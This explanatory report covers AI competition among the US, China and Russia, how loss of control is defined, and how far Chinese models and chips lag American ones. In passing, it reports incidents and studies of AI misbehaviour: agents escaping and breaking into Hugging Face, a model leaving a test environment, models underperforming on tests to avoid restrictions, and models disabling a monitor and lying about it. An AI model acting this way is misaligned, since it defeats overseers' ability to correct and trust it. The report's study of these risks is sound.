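# AI competition with China and Russia, and whether either state would lose control of advanced systems

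## What it would mean for a state to lose control of an AI system

Researchers and governments use the term "loss of control" for a failure in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and those people cannot promptly correct or stop it. This risk now concerns states as well as companies, because the United States, China and Russia all treat AI as a matter of national power. China's models trail American ones by months, and Russia relies heavily on foreign models and chips.

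Observers disagree about which state is most likely to lose control of an AI system, and some think it is China. A 2023 *Foreign Affairs* essay, published through the Washington think tank CNAS, argued that Beijing's hurry to advance has invited disaster before and could do so again with AI. A related argument is that a country that thinks it is slightly behind will accept more danger to catch up. This applies less well to Russia, which is far behind. A forum post, *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, also cites expertise, since most research on AI systems with unwanted goals, and on remedies, has come from the West, though some now comes from China.

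The other camp thinks the danger comes from whoever leads in AI, currently American companies. The podcast episode *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026) contrasts a Chinese industry focused on practical uses with an American one pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work) and, beyond that, superintelligence. The incidents that intensified the debate in 2026 were also largely American. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reported that Eric Xu, rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, publicly wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk American developers were debating.

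These two camps disagree less than they seem to, because the first is mostly concerned with how carefully a country would handle a dangerous system, and the second with who has one.

### The competition since 2017

On 20 July 2017, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, available in English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The plan called AI "a new focus of international competition". It aimed for China to match the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth over 1 trillion yuan (the 2020 target was 150 billion). It acknowledged weaknesses, including in high-end chips and original theory, and a shortage of top researchers. It also called for "safe, reliable, and controllable" development,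 and for some ability to assess and control AI security by 2025. But the concerns it listed alongside that phrase were jobs, privacy, law, international relations and social stability, so "controllable" may not mean what a safety researcher means by it.

On 1 September 2017, at the start of the Russian school year, Vladimir Putin told students, speaking about AI, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." People usually quote that line alone, but Putin also spoke of threats that are hard to predict, called it undesirable for anyone to win a monopoly, and promised that if Russia led in AI, it would share its know-how as it does its nuclear technology (Meyer, 2017, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*). A remark to students is weak evidence of a Russian programme to dominate the world through AI.

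### Models, weights and compute

Understanding the definition requires some technical vocabulary. The explanations here follow the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts.

An AI model is a computer program that learns its task from examples. During training, developers run huge amounts of text, images or other data through the model, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, called model weights, until the outputs improve. The first stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Compute is the processing power used to train the model and to run it afterwards. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far, so a model usually doesn't remain one for long.

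Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying one costs much less, because anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training. A state can therefore have a powerful system that nobody in the country knew how to build. The leading American developers mostly keep their best models' weights private and sell access over the internet. Open-weight models, by contrast, can be downloaded, run and modified by anyone. Their developers cannot recall them, and users can strip out their safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring meant to prevent harm) more easily than they could with a private model.

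Loss of control mainly concerns AI agents, which are models connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line and left to pursue a goal with little supervision. A model that only answers questions has fewer ways to act on the world.

### What counts, and what does not

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions of loss of control in laws, policy papers and research and found no consensus. Much of the disagreement is over whether the term should include cases where control can be regained. Bengio and colleagues use it only for cases where regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible", while the European Union's code of practice for AI developers does not require the loss to be irreversible. A bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate has a much broader definition, which includes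 a system that behaves contrary to its operators' instructions and, read literally, would cover many ordinary bugs.

Stix and colleagues sort loss-of-control events into three degrees by how much harm they do and how hard they are to interrupt. "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and they give human extinction as their example.

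The definition at the head of this section covers the bounded and strict cases, along with deviations that people cannot promptly correct. The narrow definition is useful to emergency planners, because they need to single out catastrophes for special treatment, as *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out. But it leaves out too much to be used for judging a state. If an agent ran unchecked in a national power grid for two days before engineers shut it down, the government would have lost control in any sense its citizens cared about. Small failures may also come first. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes loss of control as more likely to emerge gradually than all at once.

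Three other kinds of harm are easy to confuse with it.

Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system as they intend. According to Bengio and colleagues, criminal groups already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, where the system does what the criminals want and other people are harmed.

An ordinary accident is a failure that people can quickly correct. For example, a coding assistant might write faulty code, and an engineer might find the fault and withdraw the code.

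A government can also use AI deliberately to do harm. The essay from CNAS describes Beijing's use of AI tools in its crimes against humanity against the Uyghurs in Xinjiang as already catastrophic, but that charge does not involve a system escaping its operators. A state has control of a system if the system operates as the people in charge of it intend, even if their aims are monstrous.

The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, is a relatively mild example of loss of control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that escaped OpenAI agents intruded into the company's systems in July 2026. Hugging Face investigated the intrusion with the help of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, because it had found more tightly restricted American models less useful for the job.

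Misuse could become loss of control if somebody instructed a system to escape human control. Researchers also describe passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions, and such complex ones, that nobody can effectively oversee them any longer. This is a real concern, but it doesn't involve a system resisting human control, and most of the technical evidence does not address it.

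Open-weight models also make it harder to say who is responsible for a loss of control. If someone in Brazil downloads a Chinese model, removes its safeguards and then cannot stop it, the people responsible are in Brazil, even if headlines attribute the failure to Chinese AI.

### Four conditions

For a state to lose control of an advanced system, four things have to be true together:

1. Capability: the state, or a company in it, has a system able to escape or defeat human control.
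2. Access: people give that system real reach or power.
3. Misbehaviour: the system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it.
4. Failed response: those people do not notice, or do not stop it, in time.

Bengio and colleagues use three factors that correspond to the first three: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that allows it. This report treats the response as a separate factor because it depends heavily on institutions, which are where China, Russia and the United States differ most.

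Loss of control depends partly on whether an AI system can carry out long plans, deceive people, evade monitoring and make working copies of itself on other computers. Bengio and colleagues judged, from evidence predating December 2025, that AI systems showed early signs of these skills but fell short of the level needed. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025, covering eight properties that bear on loss of control. It rated the evidence "weakly plausible" for six of the eight, including strategic deception and self-preservation. This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence and does not mean that the probability is low. The paper's main criticism was that laboratory set-ups were too artificial to show how a model would behave in real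 use.

Both assessments are based on models that are now old. Besides the Hugging Face intrusion, The Straits Times reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the barriers of a British government test environment in August 2026. Escaping a test environment is still much easier than surviving a determined effort to shut the system down, which the severe scenarios require. But it no longer makes sense to treat the capability as purely hypothetical for either country.

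Access is the condition people control most directly. Bengio and colleagues divide it into how critical the surrounding systems are, what channels the AI can act through, and what it has permission to do. A model that holds the passwords to a cloud computing account could readily rent machines and copy itself onto them, while the same model answering customers' questions for a shop could not. Stix and colleagues recommend that governments start with access because nobody yet understands well enough what goes on inside the models, whereas an operator can always refuse a permission.

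An AI system can misbehave without malice or any human-like motive. Developers sometimes reward the wrong thing. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more correct. A model can also learn the wrong lesson from sound examples. Researchers trained an agent in a game where a coin always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. During training, an agent that seeks coins would have behaved the same way as one that seeks that spot.

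A misaligned system, meaning one that pursues objectives its developers did not intend, can still be under control. Uuk and colleagues point out that safeguards may contain such a system, while a perfectly aligned system would stay controllable even without them. A system's misbehaviour and a failed response to it therefore need separate treatment.

A state's response can fail because no one notices the problem. Models now often recognize when they are being tested, and in some experiments they scored lower on capability tests when told that a high score would bring restrictions. In another experiment, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about what they had done. A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence that a system is under control than it used to be. The response can also fail after the problem is noticed,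 if the people who see it lack the authority to act, are afraid to report it, or find that copies are already running elsewhere.

### How the probabilities multiply

If all four conditions must hold, the chance of losing control is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. The numbers and countries below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Imaginary country | Capability | Access | Misbehaviour | Failed response | All four |
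|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, fairly careful | 90% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 0.9% |
| Slightly behind, less careful | 50% | 50% | 30% | 30% | 2.25% |
| Far behind, careless | 2% | 80% | 40% | 50% | 0.32% |

The product can never exceed its smallest factor, so a single low number protects a country, provided the number really is low and stays low. The careless country in the last row could give its AI access to everything and its risk would still stay below 2%, because it probably has no AI that is capable enough. If the country in the middle row cut its chance of a failed response from 30% to 3%, its total risk would fall tenfold, to about 0.2%, with no change in its technology.

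The careless country's total may not stay at 0.32%. If the country obtains a copied frontier model and its capability figure jumps from 2% to 50%, its total rises to 8%, the highest of the three, even though its habits haven't changed.

The factors also depend on one another, and overlooking this is the most common error in this sort of calculation. More capable systems are harder to catch and stop. If the leader's 10% chance of a failed response describes its average system, but the chance for its most capable systems is 50%, the leader's risk is 4.5%, five times the figure in the table. Risk also accumulates over time. If each year is independent of the last, a risk of 0.9% a year comes to nearly 9% over a decade.

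Nobody has measured these four quantities for China or Russia with anything close to the table's precision. Capability is the easiest to check from outside, since testers can give Chinese and American models the same tasks and compare the results. It is much harder to find out how a ministry would behave if something went wrong.

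## How far Chinese models are behind American ones

People who compared the best Chinese and American models in 2026 put the Chinese ones six weeks to eight months behind. Others gave the gap as a percentage, usually about 3%, which makes it sound negligible. Most of the variation in these estimates comes from differences in method. The more careful ones fall between four and eight months. China's shortage of advanced chips is one likely cause of the gap.

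A capability lag is the time between one country's models reaching a level of ability and another country's models reaching the same level. To measure it, testers need a common scale of ability and each model's release date.

### How CAISI measures the lag

In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It published the results in May (CAISI, 2026). CAISI adapted item response theory, a technique from exam design that places students and exam questions on one scale, with models in place of students.

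Each model has an ability, written θ, and each task has a difficulty, written δ. CAISI assumes that a model solves a task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ turns any number into a probability:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, x is 0 and the model succeeds half the time. Its chance of success approaches 1 as its ability rises above the difficulty, and 0 as its ability falls below it.

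CAISI estimated θ and δ from test results because neither can be observed directly. It calculated the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). A task that only the strongest models solve gets a high δ. The tasks covered cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI weighted the five fields equally, so three mathematics tests together counted for no more than one test of abstract reasoning.

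Finally, CAISI plotted each model's ability against its release date and drew a straight line through each country's frontier models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) defines a frontier model as one that beat every earlier model from its own country. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines, which is how long before a Chinese model's release the American line reached the same level of ability.

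CAISI reports ability in points, and every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. GPT-5.5, from the American company OpenAI, scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14. If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, a success rate of 93%.

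The same 460 points look quite different on easier and harder tasks:

| DeepSeek V4 Pro solves the task | GPT-5.5 solves it |
|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 99% of the time |
| 50% of the time | 93% of the time |
| 10% of the time | 61% of the time |

So anyone who tests the two models mostly on easy tasks will find them nearly level, and will have measured correctly.

DeepSeek scored 800 points, close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. The trend lines showed the same lag. The margin of error on each score was only 28 points, so random error is a minor concern. A bigger problem is that the method gives each model a single score for overall ability. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking gets a score somewhere in between, which doesn't accurately reflect either skill.

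### Where DeepSeek was level and where it was not

DeepSeek V4 Pro was uneven in this way. These are the shares of each benchmark that the two models solved in CAISI's test:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 96% |
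| FrontierScience | Expert scientific reasoning | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

The mathematics tests no longer separate the models, since neither has much room left to do better. The gaps of more than 30 points are all in the last three rows. Two of those tests, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, use tasks that CAISI or its partners keep out of public view, so developers could not easily have trained on them. That is the usual explanation for such a pattern, and it is probably part of the truth. It can't be all of it, because the hacking challenges come from a public platform and the gap there is the widest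 of all. (CAISI estimated DeepSeek's 32% from a subset of the challenges.)

DeepSeek reported better results than CAISI did, with V4 Pro about as capable as two American models that were only about two months old, GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6. CAISI reran one of DeepSeek's reported tests, GPQA-Diamond, and got the same result, so DeepSeek doesn't seem to have made up its figures. But the two used different sets of tests, and CAISI's choice is more trustworthy because it committed to its list before seeing any results. Training on the outputs of American models may also have raised some of DeepSeek's scores more than others.

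CAISI's tests of other Chinese models allow a rough comparison over time. In late 2025 CAISI found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking only modestly better than DeepSeek's previous model. It was behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 on hacking and software tasks, and neither of those models was new by then. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, did better. CAISI judged it similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months, and similar in hacking to Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of four months.

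The lag appears to have shrunk from eight months to six within one spring, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but on PortBench, which Z.ai could not have seen, the model scored 42%, no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Other estimates in months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index by a similar method. For each day since 2023, it calculated how long ago the best American model had last been at the level of that day's best Chinese model. The gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. The best model was American throughout this period. The newest models in these data are from December 2025.

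Epoch AI found that open-weight models were on average four months behind closed models, whose weights are private, between January and late May 2026. This gap is a fair proxy for China's lag behind the United States, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed.

That figure depends on a generous rule. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the data and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher, the gap grew to six months.

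Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated the lag at 4.4 months in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla also compared open models with closed ones, but it used data from the evaluation group METR on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a person would need. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy. Still, its estimate is consistent with Epoch's, which was based on different data.

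*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models at hacking. The institute's tests of open models from most of 2025 had given a gap of six to ten months. The shorter figure comes from 70 narrow tasks that each test a particular skill, and the longer one from simulated multi-step attacks, where the institute had fewer tests and trusts the comparison less.

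### Why a gap of 3% is not a small gap

The top American model led the top Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field. This is the best-known percentage for the gap, and it is based on leaderboard points. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the Chinese model Dola-Seed-2.0 had about 40 fewer, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

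Percentage differences between such scores mean very little, because the zero on the scale is arbitrary. DeepSeek's CAISI score of 800 is 37% below GPT-5.5's 1260. If CAISI had added 10,000 points to every model's score, the predictions would be the same, since the formula uses only the differences between scores. DeepSeek would still be eight months behind, but its score would be only 4% lower.

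The other widely quoted percentage is more recent. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an October article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reported an estimate by the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence that the gap had fallen to about 3%, from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. The latest drop followed DeepSeek's release of V4.1 Flash in September. The steep fall probably means that Chinese models were catching up on the tests Bloomberg used. But converting 3% into months requires knowing how fast the American scores were rising, and a few per cent near the top of a test may be the hardest to gain.

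### Why the estimates in months differ

Estimates of the gap depend most on the choice of tests. The clearest example is Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) placed it about a month and a half behind on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that gives more than half its weight to agents and short coding problems. The same model was about five months behind on Epoch's index.

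Moonshot published results for its own model, Kimi K3, on 35 tests. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. None of the tests covered hacking, and hardly any covered serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 still scored below a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

In some fields, Chinese models are about level with American ones. After Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* placed the model more or less at the frontier on tests of coding agents. A comparison based only on those tests would show almost no lag.

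However, the American lead is probably larger than tests show, because testers can only compare models they can access, and Epoch warns that American companies do not always release their most capable ones. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and scaling01 suspects that longer safety testing in the United States hides perhaps another month of the lead. Chinese companies may hold models back too, though there is less sign of it. Unreleased models are also important when assessing loss of control, because a company can lose control of a system it has never released.

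It also matters who measures the gap. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, and when it published its first test of DeepSeek models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". China Daily quoted Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, as saying that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and only two to three months behind since. His estimate of two to three years is hard to reconcile with Epoch's figures, in which the lag never exceeded 14 months.

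CAISI's numbers are nevertheless fairly credible. CAISI and the British institute used different sets of hacking tasks, and both found GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6. CAISI also later published results that were better for China, which it would have been reluctant to do if it were trying to flatter American companies. Some of the Chinese experts in China Daily's article made more cautious claims than its headline did. Yu Xiaohui, the former president of a Chinese government research academy, pointed to weaknesses in demanding reasoning and tool use, close to the areas where CAISI had found the widest gaps.

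| Who measured | What they compared | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months (4 to 14) |
| Stanford AI Index | Top models on a leaderboard | March 2026 | 2.7% |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier | April 2026 | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 by a stricter rule) |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models | June 2026 | 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
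| UK AISI | Open and closed models, hacking only | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and the US frontier | July 2026 | 1.5 or 5 months, by index |
| Mozilla | Open and closed models | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | Top Chinese and American models | Autumn 2026 | 3% |

Of the estimates here, only Bloomberg's dates from the last months of 2026. In early December, the newest Chinese model on the list of evaluations kept by NIST, CAISI's parent agency, was GLM-5.3, from August. So the estimates that give the gap in months all describe the situation in September or earlier. (NIST now calls the centre CAISSI.)

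### The simulated attack on a company network

An AI system trying to escape human control would need to break into computers, among other things, so hacking tests are more relevant to loss of control than mathematics tests. The American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called "The Last Ones", in which a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

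Each model started with a foothold in the network and worked alone. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the attack on average, GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models completed it in six and seven out of ten.

The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome and asked them to turn each flaw into a working attack. The most serious attacks let the attacker run any code on the target's machine. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

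Kimi K3 was therefore well behind, but completing one attack in ten is still worrying. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulation was easier than most real networks because nobody was defending it, the models were not penalized for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately made a complete attack possible.

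The testers ran the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, to measure the most the models could do, but the versions sold to the public have them switched on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For an ordinary user, the gap between what an American model will do and what Kimi K3 will do is therefore smaller than the gap in ability, and on some tasks Kimi K3 may do more.

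Price also narrows the practical gap. UK AISI paid about $85 for a full-length run of the network attack with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and estimated that one with DeepSeek V4 Pro would cost $1.19. Someone with a fixed budget could run the weaker model about 70 times as often, though this won't help much if it always gets stuck at the same step.

### What a lag of months means

All the lags so far measure how long ago American models were at the level Chinese models have reached now, not how long Chinese models will take to reach the current American frontier. The two can differ a lot after a sudden jump like the one in April 2026. UK AISI counts Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen, and warns that its figure of four to seven months does not predict when open models will match them. scaling01 extended the trend lines and expected Chinese models to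 reach Mythos Preview's general level around March 2027, 11 months after its announcement, with a plausible range from late December 2026 to June 2027.

Catching up may have taken less time in hacking. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54% on the test that uses the 41 browser flaws (eWeek, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57% on a version of the same test. The set-ups may have differed, but if the results are comparable, Z.ai came close to Mythos Preview on this skill in about four months. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Mythos 5, which scored 78% in Z.ai's comparison.

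Progress is so fast that a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. According to scaling01, the length of software task that models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model eight months behind the leader can complete tasks only a quarter as long. This lag limits what Chinese systems could do at any given moment, including against the people in charge of them.

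But the lag is only a temporary restraint. UK AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders with the best closed models can repair their systems before the same abilities become available without the same safeguards. Chinese developers and officials also get time to prepare, since most new dangers should appear in American laboratories first. How much they can learn about those dangers depends on what American companies publish. Four to eight months is enough time to fix known software flaws, but very little time to write a regulation and train people to enforce it.

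In the previous section's calculation, China's capability at any date is therefore roughly what America's was four to eight months earlier, or perhaps a year earlier after a big jump. If the American models of spring 2026 were advanced enough to pose the risks that Eric Xu of Huawei asked about, Chinese models probably will be too by mid-2027, and their hacking ability may already be that advanced.

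## China's chips, money and researchers

Chinese AI companies trail the leading American ones by months while having a small fraction of their computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* traces chips through customs records and finds that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. US export controls explain much of the shortage. The shortage has slowed Chinese developers, but it can't be relied on to stop all of them from building a dangerous system.

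### Making the chips

An AI chip consists mainly of logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and the memory beside them that supplies their data. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, sells them under the name Ascend. It is compared mainly with the American company Nvidia.

The densest circuits require advanced lithography machines, which print patterns on silicon with light. The Dutch firm ASML makes almost all of them, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's chips, uses older machines that must print fine patterns in several passes, and each extra pass adds cost and risk. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best mass-production process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. The process the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips reaches 224 million, and Epoch expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense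 as SMIC's through 2030.

Defects are the other problem. One flaw can ruin a die, and a large die is more likely to contain one. If flaws fall at random with density D, the share of dies of area A that work is roughly

yield = e^(−D × A)

If 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work, Epoch calculates that only 12% of dies measuring 800 square millimetres would work at the same density of flaws. The same formula gives 18% for a die of 665 square millimetres, about the size of the logic dies in Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C. It gives 35% for a die of 400 square millimetres, about the size of those in its 2026 successor, the Ascend 950. Huawei probably shrank the dies so that a larger share would work.

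In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) gave SMIC's reported yields as below 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC. SMIC's low yields mattered less to Huawei in 2025 because many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC. According to Epoch, Huawei got round the export controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo. TSMC has since stopped supplying Sophgo.

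The Ascend 950 is rated to do about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, and about a seventh as much as Nvidia's newer B300.

### High-bandwidth memory

For now, memory limits Huawei's output more than logic chips do. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies, and China has only begun to make it in quantity. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks abroad before American controls on HBM took effect around the end of 2024. Epoch expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

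Epoch therefore built its estimate of Huawei's 2026 production from the memory up, asking how many chips each source could supply:

| Source of memory | Chip | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 |
| New Chinese HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 |

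The total is 1.5 million chips, half of them without any HBM. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected the same total. The smuggling figures are the least certain, because Epoch inferred them from unusually high revenue at two distributors and calls them speculative.

Epoch compares these chips with Nvidia's by converting both into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same arithmetic. An Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100 and a 910C as about three quarters, so Huawei's total is about 880,000. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips each equal nearly four H100s, for a total of 23 million. Huawei's total is 3.8% of Nvidia's, the source of Epoch's widely quoted "less than 4%". The upper end of Epoch's margin of error is 6%.

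Epoch's estimates for later years assume that Huawei has only Chinese-made HBM. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to increase its HBM production from 5,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch assigned Huawei 75% of this memory in 2026 and 65% in 2028, as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. It added the output of a smaller firm, XMC, then subtracted defective memory and allowed five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. It assumed that Nvidia would use 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44% in 2028. On these assumptions, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028.

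This looks like rapid catching up, but Nvidia's chips also do more arithmetic for every gigabyte of memory. Epoch expects that advantage to grow from 2.7-fold to 9-fold over the same two years. Multiplying the two gaps gives the gap in compute:

- 2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200
- 2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

So a nearly sevenfold improvement in memory would only halve the gap in compute, and Huawei would still make about 1% of what Nvidia makes. In Epoch's optimistic scenario, Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at most 18% of Nvidia's expected output in 2028.

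Huawei fares worst against Nvidia when chips are compared on arithmetic. Its chips do better on memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves in and out of memory, which matters a great deal when a model is writing its answers. By that measure, Huawei's output of chips using Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would be 1.4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028.

Huawei's main hope of getting around the lithography limit is to stack logic dies as well as memory. It plans to do this in its AI chips from 2030, and export controls don't cover many of the tools it needs. Nvidia will probably start stacking logic dies in 2028, and its dies will be denser. Huawei presented a faster chip schedule in September 2026, but Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, still thought it unlikely to catch up by 2030. That month Huawei also postponed selling its AI chips abroad because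 it could not meet demand at home (Shilov 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

### Clusters and software

A country with weak chips can try to compensate by connecting more of them. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that China might need 300,000 Ascend 910Cs to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, with a higher electricity bill and a system that is harder to engineer.

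Huawei is good at linking many chips into one system. One of its current systems links 384 chips, where Nvidia's standard rack links 72, and Huawei planned to ship a system of 8,192 in the last quarter of 2026. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because every chip in Nvidia's rack can send data to the others at full speed at the same time, while distant chips in Huawei's largest systems share links that can become congested. The performance of those systems therefore depends on how well the software keeps heavy traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well its design works.

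The software is weaker than the networking. Developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, which is more than a decade older than Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Blablová and Rahman reported complaints about CANN's crashes, instability and poor documentation. According to Epoch, Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they still could not complete a training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. As a compromise, many Chinese teams in 2025 trained their models on Nvidia chips and ran the finished models on Huawei's.

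That compromise may be temporary. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained a model with one trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* discusses whether that claim is plausible. Every attempt to train on domestic chips exposes faults that Huawei can fix. Nvidia improved CUDA in much the same way, through years of work with demanding customers.

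### Electricity and the Horinger data centre

Electricity is the only input to AI computing that China has in abundance. This lets it run inefficient chips, but the number of chips it can get still limits its computing capacity. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest for AI, but it has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

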